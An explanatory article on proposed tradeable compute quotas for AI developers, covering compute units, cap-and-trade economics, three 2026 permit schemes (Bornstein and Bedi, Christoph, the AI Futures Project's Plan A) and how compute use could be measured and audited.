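# Tradeable Compute Quotas Among AI Developers

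## What is a tradeable compute quota, and what is it for?

A tradeable compute quota is an AI developer's share of a limit on computing power. The developer may sell some or all of that share, or buy more from others. "Compute" means the computing power used to train AI models, run them, or do research on them. A government, or a group of developers acting together, would fix the total compute that everyone under the rules may use in a year, divide it into permits, and let the holders trade them. Economists call this arrangement cap-and-trade, and governments have used it for decades to limit air pollution and fishing. As of December 2026, tradeable compute quotas appear to exist only as proposals.

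### Units and scale

The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the training of the most advanced language models close to 10²⁷ FLOP, a one followed by 27 zeros.

The industry rents and bills for compute in GPU-hours rather than by the arithmetic step. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that most developers use, running for one hour. A new chip may do several times as much arithmetic in an hour as an old one, so analysts convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia announced in 2022.

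If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed in the kind of arithmetic that training mostly uses, it completes roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million GPU-hours, or 100,000 H100s running continuously for nine and a half months.

Running finished models uses compute on the same scale as training them, and a permit system that counted only training would leave all of it out. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a large chatbot needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to answer an average query, and that OpenAI uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day. That is about as much as one frontier training run. The estimate assumes short replies and uses a 2025 prompt count, so the present figure is probably higher.

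### Why regulators look to compute

Three technical inputs go into an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it abroad in minutes, and the sender still has it afterwards. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects and can't be copied this way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on this difference. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. A government can forbid the sale of chips to a particular buyer, and inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Very few firms can design advanced chips, manufacture them, or build the machines used to make them, and at some of these steps there is only one firm.

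Much of the metering already happens. Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud providers track their customers' use to the GPU-hour to bill them.

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe a weakness in this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, and some powerful systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, a ten-thousandth of a frontier run today. A small, specialised model could therefore be dangerous and still fall below the threshold of almost any compute rule. Heim and colleagues answer that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as adding compute keeps making models more capable. That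 is a fair answer for rules aimed at the leading developers, but it does not help with an ability that took a lot of compute last year and takes little now. Because compute requirements keep falling, a cap fixed in FLOP also gets looser in practice every year unless someone lowers it.

### Cap-and-trade in three steps

A regulator first caps the total compute that all covered developers together may use or own in a period. It then issues permits (often called "allowances") up to the cap, each of which gives the right to use or own one unit of compute. A developer's quota is the number of permits it holds. The regulator lets developers buy and sell permits among themselves. A developer that exceeds its quota pays a penalty, because otherwise it could ignore the cap.

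Suppose two developers, A and B, each want to use 60 million GPU-hours this year. The regulator caps total use at 100 million and gives each developer permits for 50 million, so each must give up 10 million. A has inefficient software that it can improve, so its cuts cost $1 per GPU-hour. B's software is already efficient, so its cuts cost $5 per GPU-hour. Without trade, the cuts cost A $10 million and B $50 million. If A instead sells B permits for 10 million GPU-hours at $3 per GPU-hour, A cuts its use by 20 million GPU-hours at a cost of $20 million, collects $30 million, and comes out $10 million ahead. B pays $30 million to avoid a $50 million loss. Total use is 100 million GPU-hours either way, but trade reduces the total cost of meeting the cap from $60 million to $20 million.

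The idea of tradeable pollution rights comes from *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968), by the Canadian economist John Dales. Dales proposed that a public board decide how much waste a region's waters could take in a year, issue rights to discharge only that much, and let factories and towns trade the rights. This would spare the board from working out each factory's cleanup costs. Factories that could clean up cheaply would sell their rights to those that could not, and trading would set the price. In 2005 the European Union applied the same principle to carbon dioxide, creating what was then the largest market of its kind.

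A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, but the harm from a given amount of compute depends on how it is used. A million GPU-hours would require the same permits whether they went into translating manuals or into training a model that helps people to build weapons. Christoph, who favours compute permits, concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and suggests requiring developers with weak safeguards to hold more permits for each unit of compute than developers with strong ones.

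A credit programme is similar to a tradeable quota but has no cap. As Bornstein and Bedi describe it, the regulator sets a baseline for every company, gives credits to those that stay below it, and requires those above it to buy credits. Each new company that stays below the baseline earns new credits, so the total can grow without limit.

### Four rules that sound alike

Writers use "compute cap", "compute limit" and "compute threshold" loosely for rules that have quite different effects. For example, a developer might plan to train five separate models in a year, using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

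A *threshold* triggers duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer in the example would have extra duties in Europe for all five models, but none of them would cross California's threshold. It could still train all five in both places, because a threshold does not limit how much compute anyone uses.

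A *ceiling on a single training run* forbids models above a certain size. Despite its title, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, mainly proposes a ceiling of this type. It would ban developing AI systems with more than a set amount of compute. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer could train its five models and fifty more like them.

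A *cap on total use* limits all compute use combined. Suppose the regulator divides the cap into fixed shares, and this developer's share is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three of the models fit within that share, and the other two have to wait until next year, however safe or useful they may be.

With a *tradeable quota* of the same size, the developer can still train all five models if it can buy permits for the missing 10²⁶ FLOP from others, who must then use that much less compute. The industry's total stays the same, and the developer must decide whether the last two models are worth the price of the permits.

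A single scheme can combine these rules. Christoph would use a threshold to identify high-stakes training runs and apply a cap with tradeable permits only to those runs. Christoph acknowledges that a developer may avoid this threshold, like others, by splitting a large job into pieces that each stay below it.

### Three aims, and three different designs

People who want compute quotas do not all want them for the same reason, and the reason largely settles what a permit should count.

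Some people want to slow the arrival of dangerous AI abilities. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this "pacing" and defines it as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level of AI capability. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *How to pace the US frontier*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes postponing AI that far surpasses humans, potentially for decades.

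*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) argues for slowing AI development through compute. A real slowdown must either reduce an input to AI development, such as compute or labour, or make developers use it less efficiently. Whichever a regulator chooses, a developer can cheat by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute, so someone has to track the compute. Larsen and Dean would have companies shift compute from capabilities R&D, meaning research and training that make models more capable, to safety research and customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. They do not think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

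Bornstein and Bedi want tradeable quotas to save energy and widen access to compute. They calculate that OpenAI's chatbot traffic alone uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and they object that the cost of compute shuts universities and small companies out of advanced AI. Under their scheme, a company that runs its models efficiently could sell its spare permits to wasteful rivals. The energy argument is straightforward, but the access argument is weaker, because a small company that sells its permits gains money and gives up the right to use the compute to a buyer that may well be one of the largest companies.

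The remaining aim is to share the gains when machines take over paid work. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is both a scenario and a policy recommendation, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 while AI and robots transform the economy. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast episode about the scenario, say its countries limit growth with compute cap-and-trade and spend the proceeds on a citizens' dividend, at a time when only 8% of Americans still have jobs. Christoph suggests a more modest use of the money, to pay for auditors and safety testing in countries that lack them.

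These aims call for different designs. Larsen and Dean give an illustrative company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D and 19% on serving customers. After pacing, the shares are 19% and 51%, which is a success for someone who wants to slow AI down. Bornstein and Bedi would cap the use that grew, since their permits cover only running models for customers. They deliberately leave out training because they fear that a blanket cap would damage research. They also measure permits in units of electrical power. That suits a scheme for saving energy but would work poorly for slowing AI, because a developer that doubled the efficiency of its chips could do twice the research on the same permits.

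The aims conflict most directly over efficiency. The whole purpose of an energy scheme is to increase it, but under a scheme to slow AI, every efficiency gain lets developers get more capability out of each permit, so the regulator has to lower the cap to compensate.

A quota meant to fund a dividend for citizens needs yet another design. The regulator has to sell the permits, since free ones raise no money, and the permits should cover running models as well as training them, because models do the work people used to do when they are run. The government may also come to depend on the income. If issuing more permits would bring in more money, it has a motive to loosen the cap, which supporters of pacing would oppose.

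### What exists in December 2026

None of the compute rules now in force is a tradeable quota. The EU and California set compute thresholds. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which limits how much compute Chinese developers can get but creates no permits that developers could trade.

Markets in compute itself are easy to mistake for quota markets. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips. Each contract represents 730 GPU-hours, about one chip for a month, and would be settled in cash. The contracts were still under an extended US regulatory review in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). That article's headline refers to a proposal by Hyperbolic's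 CEO, Jasper Zhang, to let firms resell chip time they have reserved but no longer need.

A compute future protects its buyer against a rise in rental prices, and a resold reservation gives its buyer time on a chip. Neither limits the total amount of compute, which can grow as fast as factories make chips. Under a quota system, a developer would need both chip time and a permit to use it, and would pay for each separately.

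## Which schemes have been proposed, and how would each one work?

Three proposals, all from 2026, describe a compute quota that developers could trade. Bornstein and Bedi would limit the running of models, Christoph would limit high-stakes training runs, and the AI Futures Project would limit the building of chips and robots. The small number of proposals is unsurprising, because regulators seldom use trading outside environmental and natural-resource law. In *Regulatory Trading*, Weisbach (2023) found only isolated exceptions, such as taxi licences, airport landing slots and liquor licences. Writers have proposed trading in other fields too, but lawmakers have adopted few, if any, of those ideas.

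### Free permits for running models

Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, a governing body gives permits each year to every company whose computing exceeds a set number of FLOP. Each permit lets its holder draw a certain amount of electrical power, such as one megawatt, for inference (running finished models). Companies can trade permits or bank them for a later year, and they pay a heavy penalty if they exceed their permits. The permits are free because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would move abroad rather than pay for them. The government therefore earns nothing from issuing them, and companies that need extra permits pay the companies that sell them.

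Each company's allocation follows a rule borrowed from carbon markets:

A = O × B × C

A is the number of permits. O is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi measure by the FLOP it uses. B is a benchmark, in watts per FLOP, for how much power an efficient company needs. C is an "assistance factor" that the regulator can set differently for each company.

Suppose two companies each do 1,000 units of computing, the benchmark is one watt per unit, and C is 1. Each company gets permits for 1,000 watts. One has efficient chips and software and needs only 800 watts, so it can sell permits for 200. The other needs 1,250 watts, so it is 250 short. If it buys the 200 on offer, it must still improve its efficiency or do less computing to make up the remaining 50.

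Bornstein and Bedi also offer a mathematical proof that companies would compute less under their scheme. In their model, a company chooses x, the number of FLOP it uses in a year. More computing improves its models, whose error falls as 1/x^k, where k is a positive number. Each FLOP costs a. The company picks the x that makes −x^(−k) − ax as large as possible, which happens when one more FLOP reduces the error by just as much as it costs:

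x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now give the company permits for F FLOP, and let it buy or sell permits at a price of b per FLOP. Using a FLOP costs a as before, and it also costs b, because the company could have sold the permit instead. The solution has the same form, with a + b in place of a:

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

Since b is positive, the company uses less. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, its use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The size of the free allocation doesn't affect how much the company uses, only how many permits it sells or buys. If it starts with permits for all 10 units, it sells 2.9 of them and is better off than without the scheme. It breaks even if its free permits cover about 83% of its former use.

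### Would that cap hold?

The proof depends on assumptions about the price and the allocation that Bornstein and Bedi do not test. The calculations that follow are an independent check and do not come from their paper.

The model takes the permit price as given. If every company resembled the one above, each would want to sell 2.9 units of permits and nobody would want to buy. The price would drop to zero, and every company would go back to using 10 units. Permits have a price only when the regulator issues fewer than companies would like to use. If it gave each company permits for 7.1 units, the price would settle at 0.01 and use would fall to 7.1. The reduction comes from the tight cap, which the proof assumes by setting b above zero.

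The model also treats the allocation as fixed, but the rule A = O × B × C makes it depend on how much the company computes. If E is the company's own power use in watts per FLOP, then A permits let it perform A/E FLOP. Suppose that O is the number of FLOP the company uses in the current year. Every extra FLOP then takes up one FLOP's worth of permits and brings in BC/E worth of new ones. The permit cost of an extra FLOP is no longer b. It is

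b(1 − BC/E)

For a company exactly at the benchmark (C = 1), this cost is zero, so the scheme gives it no reason to compute less. For a more efficient company, the cost is negative, so the scheme pays it to compute more. The table uses the same values as before (k = 1, a = b = 0.01).

| Company's power use per FLOP | Computing with no scheme | With a fixed allocation | With an allocation that grows with use |
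|---|---|---|---|
| 25% above the benchmark | 10 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| At the benchmark | 10 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 20% below the benchmark | 10 | 7.1 | 11.5 |

Total use has no cap in the right-hand column. If all the companies double their computing, the regulator has to issue twice as many permits. The rule limits average power per FLOP but not total power, so it is an efficiency standard with trading, very close to the credit programmes that Bornstein and Bedi contrast with cap-and-trade.

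A company is allowed to perform O × B × C/E FLOP, where B is the benchmark. Bornstein and Bedi expect B to fall every year as companies become more efficient, and they think this will reduce the number of FLOP. But if E falls in proportion to B, that number stays the same.

A rolling average solves much of this problem. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU measures output for its carbon permits over two years. If O is a company's average use over the two preceding years, its use this year doesn't affect how many permits it gets this year. The regulator then knows the total number of permits before the year begins, and that total is a real cap for the year.

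Companies still have an incentive to compute more, though, because this year's FLOP count towards the next two allocations. If a company at the benchmark values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, and the permit price is steady, the future permits it earns from an extra FLOP are worth 85.5% of the permit it uses up. The extra FLOP therefore costs it 14.5% of b. A company 20% more efficient than the benchmark gains by computing more. Because the year's total is fixed, companies competing for permits on these terms push up the price without changing the total.

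The permitted amount of computing can rise or fall over several years. If companies on average need 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark, and use every permit they get, it grows by about 16% a year. If they need 10% more than the benchmark, it shrinks by about 6% a year. A regulator could therefore tighten the cap by keeping the benchmark below the industry's average power per FLOP. But AI chips and software improve quickly, so a benchmark that was demanding when the regulator set it could be generous two years later.

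A simpler repair is for the regulator to fix the total number of permits first and use the formula only to divide up that total. The EU does this with its free carbon permits. If the formula would give out more than the total set aside, the EU cuts every company's allocation by the same percentage.

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposes a cap that would cover only high-stakes training runs, which a regulator would identify by how much compute they use and other signs of what the finished model might be able to do. The regulator would auction at least some of the permits, and the proceeds would fund auditing and testing in other countries.

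Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rules. Christoph wants only to make obeying the rules cheaper than evading them, and does not expect a regulator to watch every run as it happens. Countries in the scheme could recognise each other's audits, so that a developer would not need a separate audit in each country. Christoph leaves open whether the regulator would be national or international.

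This scheme differs from the others in its risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess a developer's safeguards and the risk that people will misuse its models, and the multiplier would depend on the result. Christoph gives no formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. If one permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP at a multiplier of 1, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 1,000 permits. A developer with strong safeguards might get a multiplier of 0.8 and need 800 permits for that run, while one with weak safeguards might get 1.5 and need 1,500. At $100,000 a permit, they would pay $80 million and $150 million respectively.

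Suppose the developer with weak safeguards could bring its multiplier down to 1 by spending $40 million on security and testing. It would then need 500 fewer permits, which would save it $50 million at $100,000 per permit. If permits cost $60,000, it would save only $30 million and would have no financial reason to do the work. The reward for safety therefore depends on the permit price, which may depend on factors unrelated to safety, such as how many developers are planning large runs that year. The reward also depends on the size of the run. A developer planning a run half as large would save only $25 million even at $100,000 per permit, so it would not spend the $40 million either.

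The multiplier also lets total compute vary under a fixed cap. If the regulator issues 10,000 permits and every developer has a multiplier of 1.5, they can use about 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. If they all improve to 0.8, they can use 1.25 × 10²⁸, nearly twice as much. That is reasonable if better safeguards make the extra training safe, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the cap to slow AI down, since the compute limit loosens whenever evaluators give better ratings. The regulator could prevent this by rescaling the multipliers so that they average 1. The number of permits a developer needs would then depend on how it compared with its rivals, and could rise even if its own safeguards had not changed.

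Timing is also a problem, because a developer would need its permits before a run begins, but evaluators can't test a model until it exists. The regulator would have to base the multiplier on the developer's security, plans and earlier models, or adjust the number of permits owed after the run. In the second case, a developer whose model turned out to be more dangerous than expected would need hundreds more permits for a run it had already finished.

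Christoph compares the multiplier to bank capital rules, which require banks to fund a larger share of their riskier lending with shareholders' money, and admits that those rules have had problems with measurement and gaming. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks bought large amounts of mortgage securities that required little capital because they had top credit ratings, and many of those securities then lost most of their value. Bank regulators had decades of records on which loans people repay, but AI evaluators have no comparable record of which models cause catastrophes. Their multipliers would therefore rest much more on judgement, and developers would have good reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

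Christoph concedes that the EU issued too many carbon permits at first and that prices crashed, but points out that regulators then tightened the cap and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. A regulator using risk multipliers could easily make the same mistake, because it would have to choose the number of permits before it knew the average multiplier. If developers scored better than expected, there would be too many permits.

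### Plan A: auctioned permits to build chips and robots

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, includes the most ambitious scheme. Under its package of policies, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and other countries join them. The group does not expect governments to adopt these policies, but it does predict that they would have the effects it describes if adopted.

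In the scenario, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to closely monitored special economic zones. They also cap how many robots and how much compute each country may build. Governments auction permits up to the cap and pay the proceeds to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies can trade the permits freely.

Under Plan A, a permit covers building a chip or a robot. Once a company owns a chip, it can run it as much as it likes without another permit. Other parts of the plan restrain what AI can do: companies must publish their research, capabilities may not exceed an agreed ceiling, and the United States and China can each destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down. The permit market is mainly meant to slow industrial growth and raise money.

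The scenario lets robots and compute grow fourfold a year, while Rodriguez and Cox, in their podcast summary, give a limit of one doubling a year. That doubling may be a limit on economic growth, since their summary has the AI population doubling "once or twice a year" while the economy grows by about 85%. Or the limit may change over time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which objects that so much compute would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous, puts the increase in total compute at about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. That is about 4.6-fold a year until 2033 and slightly less than a doubling a year afterwards, so fourfold is the better figure for the early 2030s.

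The cap would allow the United States 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, or about 14 H100s for every American. If each H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, they could complete about 60,000 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. The cap would limit growth from a very high level, and it would not stop anyone from training a model of today's size.

A permit for one robot costs around $200,000 in 2032, and the dividend that year is $45,000. These figures are consistent if permits are bought that year for all 80 million robots under the cap. The permits would then raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of some 345 million Americans. If only new robots needed permits, fourfold growth to 80 million would add 60 million robots that year, and their permits would raise about $35,000 a person. Compute permits could supply the remaining $10,000 at a price of around $900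 per H100-equivalent.

On the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, discuss a dividend of $1 million a year that reaches $10 million by 2040. Paying $10 million to every American would cost more than 100 times what the US economy produced in 2025. The AI Futures Project expects world output to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, so the figure is possible within the scenario. Even so, the dividend would have to grow faster than the economy. From 2032 to 2040, it would grow about 220-fold, while an economy growing by 85% a year would grow about 140-fold. These numbers are a poor guide to what an auction would raise in an economy like today's, where permits would be worth far less.

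Plan A might need a second permit market, for ordinary phones and laptops. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan estimates that linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers would give enough compute to train one frontier model. Nobody could assemble that many in secret today. If production looked likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could cap it and issue tradeable permits, or require new consumer chips that cannot train AI. They could also combine the two by capping only chips without the new design.

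### Is Plan A's auction a tax under another name?

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) conclude in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that Plan A's permits amount to a tax on capital (physical equipment, including chips and robots) combined with a basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone).

The argument starts from a simple model of the economy in which production needs physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can supply the thinking. As long as some essential thinking requires people, human work stays scarce and keeps earning a large share of all income. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, people are no longer essential. AI software is not scarce either, because anyone with the hardware can run another copy. Hardware then limits production, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

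At that point, inequality depends almost entirely on who owns the hardware and how much of its income the state redistributes. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of people's incomes relative to the average. If the state takes a share τ of all capital income and pays it out equally, the variance is multiplied by (1 − τ)², so a 50% rate would reduce it to a quarter. Auctioning permits and paying everyone a dividend from the proceeds has the same kind of effect, because the money comes from hardware owners.

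In the model by Growiec and colleagues, charging for hardware works better than charging for AI services. They say a "token tax" on the text and images that AI models produce would work for a while, but would lose its effect as AI software's share of income shrank. They also think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because the company has to pay before it builds the machine. Their main reservation about permits is that ownership stays as concentrated as before. They prefer "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a non-sellable stake in the machines. With a dividend, by contrast, the capital owners who pay for it have a reason to lobby for a smaller one.

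The comparison with a tax works well for the question Growiec and colleagues ask, which is who ends up with the money. But unlike a tax, a permit to build does not charge for machines that already exist, and it makes them more valuable. If a new robot requires a $200,000 permit and an old one does not, the owners of old robots gain up to $200,000 on each. If the number of machines grows fourfold each year, this advantage fades quickly, because the old machines are only a quarter of the total after one year and a sixteenth after two.

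A capital tax could also continue if governments removed the limit on robots and compute. Permits would then be worth nothing, and the dividend would need another source of money. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market structure and people's preferences out of their model, so it can't predict how large a dividend the auctions would support.

### Other ideas

Earlier proposals on AI safety research forums relied on taxes or thresholds and did not include trading. One proposal would have charged developers for each training run, using a formula based on the model's number of parameters (its adjustable values) and the amount and type of training data. Developers of small, specialised models would have paid almost nothing. This kind of charge makes large models more expensive but does not limit total compute. Larsen and Dean's more recent plan limits the share of its compute that each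 company can use for capabilities R&D, but does not include tradeable permits.

*cap and trade question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes replacing Plan A's permit market with a matchmaker. The post argues that if permission to develop AI only ever costs developers money, some will set up secret laboratories, which will become more dangerous as the world's supply of compute grows. The matchmaker would make working openly more profitable than hiding. It would introduce developers of risky algorithms to safety laboratories and sponsors, help them pass the required checks, and take a commission on the profits.

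A commenter replied that high charges may lead people to give up rather than go underground. A larger problem is that the proposed matchmaker would not limit compute. If it succeeded, developers would find partners and money more easily, and AI development might well speed up.

### The three schemes compared

| | Free permits for running models | Permits weighted by risk | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
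| Published | January 2026 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main aim | Save energy and help efficient companies | Reward developers for better safeguards | Slow industrial growth and share the gains |
| What the cap limits | Power used to run models for customers | Compute for high-stakes training runs, adjusted for risk | Chips and robots that each country may build |
| Who issues permits | A governing body | A regulator, national or international | Governments, under an international deal |
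| How developers first get them | Free, by the formula A = O × B × C | By auction, at least in part | By auction to the highest bidder |
| Who may trade | Companies above a set number of FLOP | Developers of high-stakes models | Companies that build chips or robots |
| Where the money goes | To companies that sell spare permits | Partly to auditing and testing in countries that lack them | To the public, as a dividend |
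| What could loosen the cap | Allocations that grow with a company's use | Lenient risk scores | The agreed growth limit, about fourfold a year at first |

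## What would a permit count, and how would anyone check its use?

The tradeable schemes proposed so far count electrical power for running models, compute in high-stakes training runs, or new chips and robots. A regulator could instead count GPU-hours, the chips a company owns, or the share of its compute that goes into capabilities R&D. None of these is both easy to check and close to what a scheme for slowing AI is meant to limit. An inspector at a factory can count the new chips but can't tell from the count how they will be used. The share used for capabilities R&D is much closer to the target, but an inspector could find it only in the company's own records.

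### Five candidate units

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | How easily it trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in one training run | The computing that went into a particular model | Experiments, customer use, and runs too small for the rule | Easy to divide, but only a few developers make large runs |
| GPU-hours per year | All use, on owned or rented chips | The purpose of the computing, and how much work each hour did | Very easily, once every type of chip has a conversion rate |
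| Chips owned | The capacity to compute | Rented chips, hours of use, purpose | Less easily, since a seller must first sell or switch off chips |
| New chips built | Growth in capacity | Chips already in use, and purpose | Easily, before the chips are made |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities R&D | Purpose | The size of the company | Not until someone converts it into an amount |

FLOP in a single training run is the unit closest to existing law, since the EU and California both use it to set their thresholds. Developers report their own FLOP figures, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify them.

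Even accurate figures would leave out most research. Developers improve their software by trying out ideas, and each trial uses compute, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out. Tadepalli uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

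In this model, a company that doubles its R&D compute and keeps the same researchers makes progress about 37% faster. It could do so without running any single experiment large enough to need a permit.

Frontier models may also use too little training compute to fall under a rule for very large runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training. A reply in the same discussion narrows this to most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more. Still, 10²⁶ FLOP is a tenth of the figure Bornstein and Bedi give for the most advanced models. A permit scheme that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss most of those Claude models, and one that started much lower would have to cover many more developers.

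GPU-hours include experiments, training and serving customers, and they are counted against the user of a chip rather than its owner. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. If permits were based on chip ownership, OpenAI's cloud providers would need most of the permits for its work. They could pass on the cost in the rent, so the scheme might still restrain total compute, but the regulator couldn't tell from the permits how much each developer was using. An ownership permit would also cost the same whether the chip ran all year or for one afternoon, which would give the owner a reason to keep it running.

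With permits for new chips, the regulator needs to check each chip only once, at the factory. But such permits don't affect chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) relies on an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million of these for frontier AI. The exempt stock also grows quickly while governments negotiate. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. If shipments held steady, each quarter's delay in starting the scheme would exempt another 2 million H100-equivalents from Broadcom alone.

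### Turning different chips into one unit

The usual conversion compares arithmetic speed. If a new chip does 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100, it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and an hour on it counts as 2.5 H100-hours. A company with 100,000 H100s and 40,000 of the new chips has 200,000 H100-equivalents. It would need permits for about 1.75 billion H100-hours to run them all for a year.

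A chip's usefulness depends on its speed, its memory for holding the model, and its links for passing data to other chips. The think tank IFP describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. A permit that counted only arithmetic speed would count the two equally, although the extra memory helps the H200 serve large models. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for running models by their memory and links as well as their speed.

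Suppose an hour on either chip takes one permit, but the H200 handles 40% more customer requests in that hour. Developers could then handle 40% more requests on the same permits by switching to H200s, and chipmakers would have a reason to design chips that the conversion table undervalued. The regulator could set separate rates for training and serving customers, but it would then have to know what each chip was doing, which counting GPU-hours was supposed to make unnecessary.

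Identical chips can also do very different amounts of computing in the same time, which *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai* attributes to software, networking and how the operator divides up the work. A company that gets 50% of its chips' top speed does two-thirds more computing per hour than one that gets 30%. Permits in GPU-hours would reward the more efficient company, while permits in FLOP would treat both alike. But a regulator can count hours from billing records, and would find it much harder to establish how many operations a chip performed.

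A market also needs every company to use the same conversion table. If company A counted a chip as two H100-equivalents and company B counted the same chip as three, permits for six H100-hours would give A three hours on the chip and B only two. A sale from B to A would then increase real computing without changing the number of permits. The regulator would have to add new chips to the table, and correcting an old rate could be expensive. If the regulator raised a chip's rate from 2.5 to 3, a company with 40,000 of those chips would be short by 20,000 H100-equivalents.

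### How a company would report its compute

Larsen and Dean's November 2026 plan to limit capabilities R&D includes the most detailed proposal for checking how companies use compute. The plan relies on "verified compute allocation disclosures", which are audited reports of what a company used its compute for. A tradeable limit would need the same records.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the employee or customer account responsible. Research entries also identify the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any other jobs or agents that the job launched. For customer use, the log records which model ran, how much text it processed, and whether the company later trained on the results. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

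The company then weights the hours by chip type and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle because of breakdowns, spare machines kept ready, or new racks not yet started up.

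The next step is a public report, perhaps every two weeks, which an outside auditor verifies. It gives the share of compute in each category, the chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that category were mislabelled, 30 independent draws would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from its description.

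Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these reports in documents where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect that the legal risk would make chief executives and boards check their companies' figures more carefully.

As Lifland explains in the case for such disclosures, an auditor must confirm that the compute it can see went where the company says it did, and that the company uses no compute outside the auditor's view. Both checks matter even for a rule that never mentions compute. For example, enforcing a ban on using a new model for a company's own AI research until several months after training it requires verifying that none of the company's chips is running the model for research during that time.

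### Where does capabilities research end?

Larsen and Dean concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities research. They think the exact boundary doesn't matter as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute classed as something else. That condition is hard to meet because, for example, a method for finding a model's faults may also help to train a better one.

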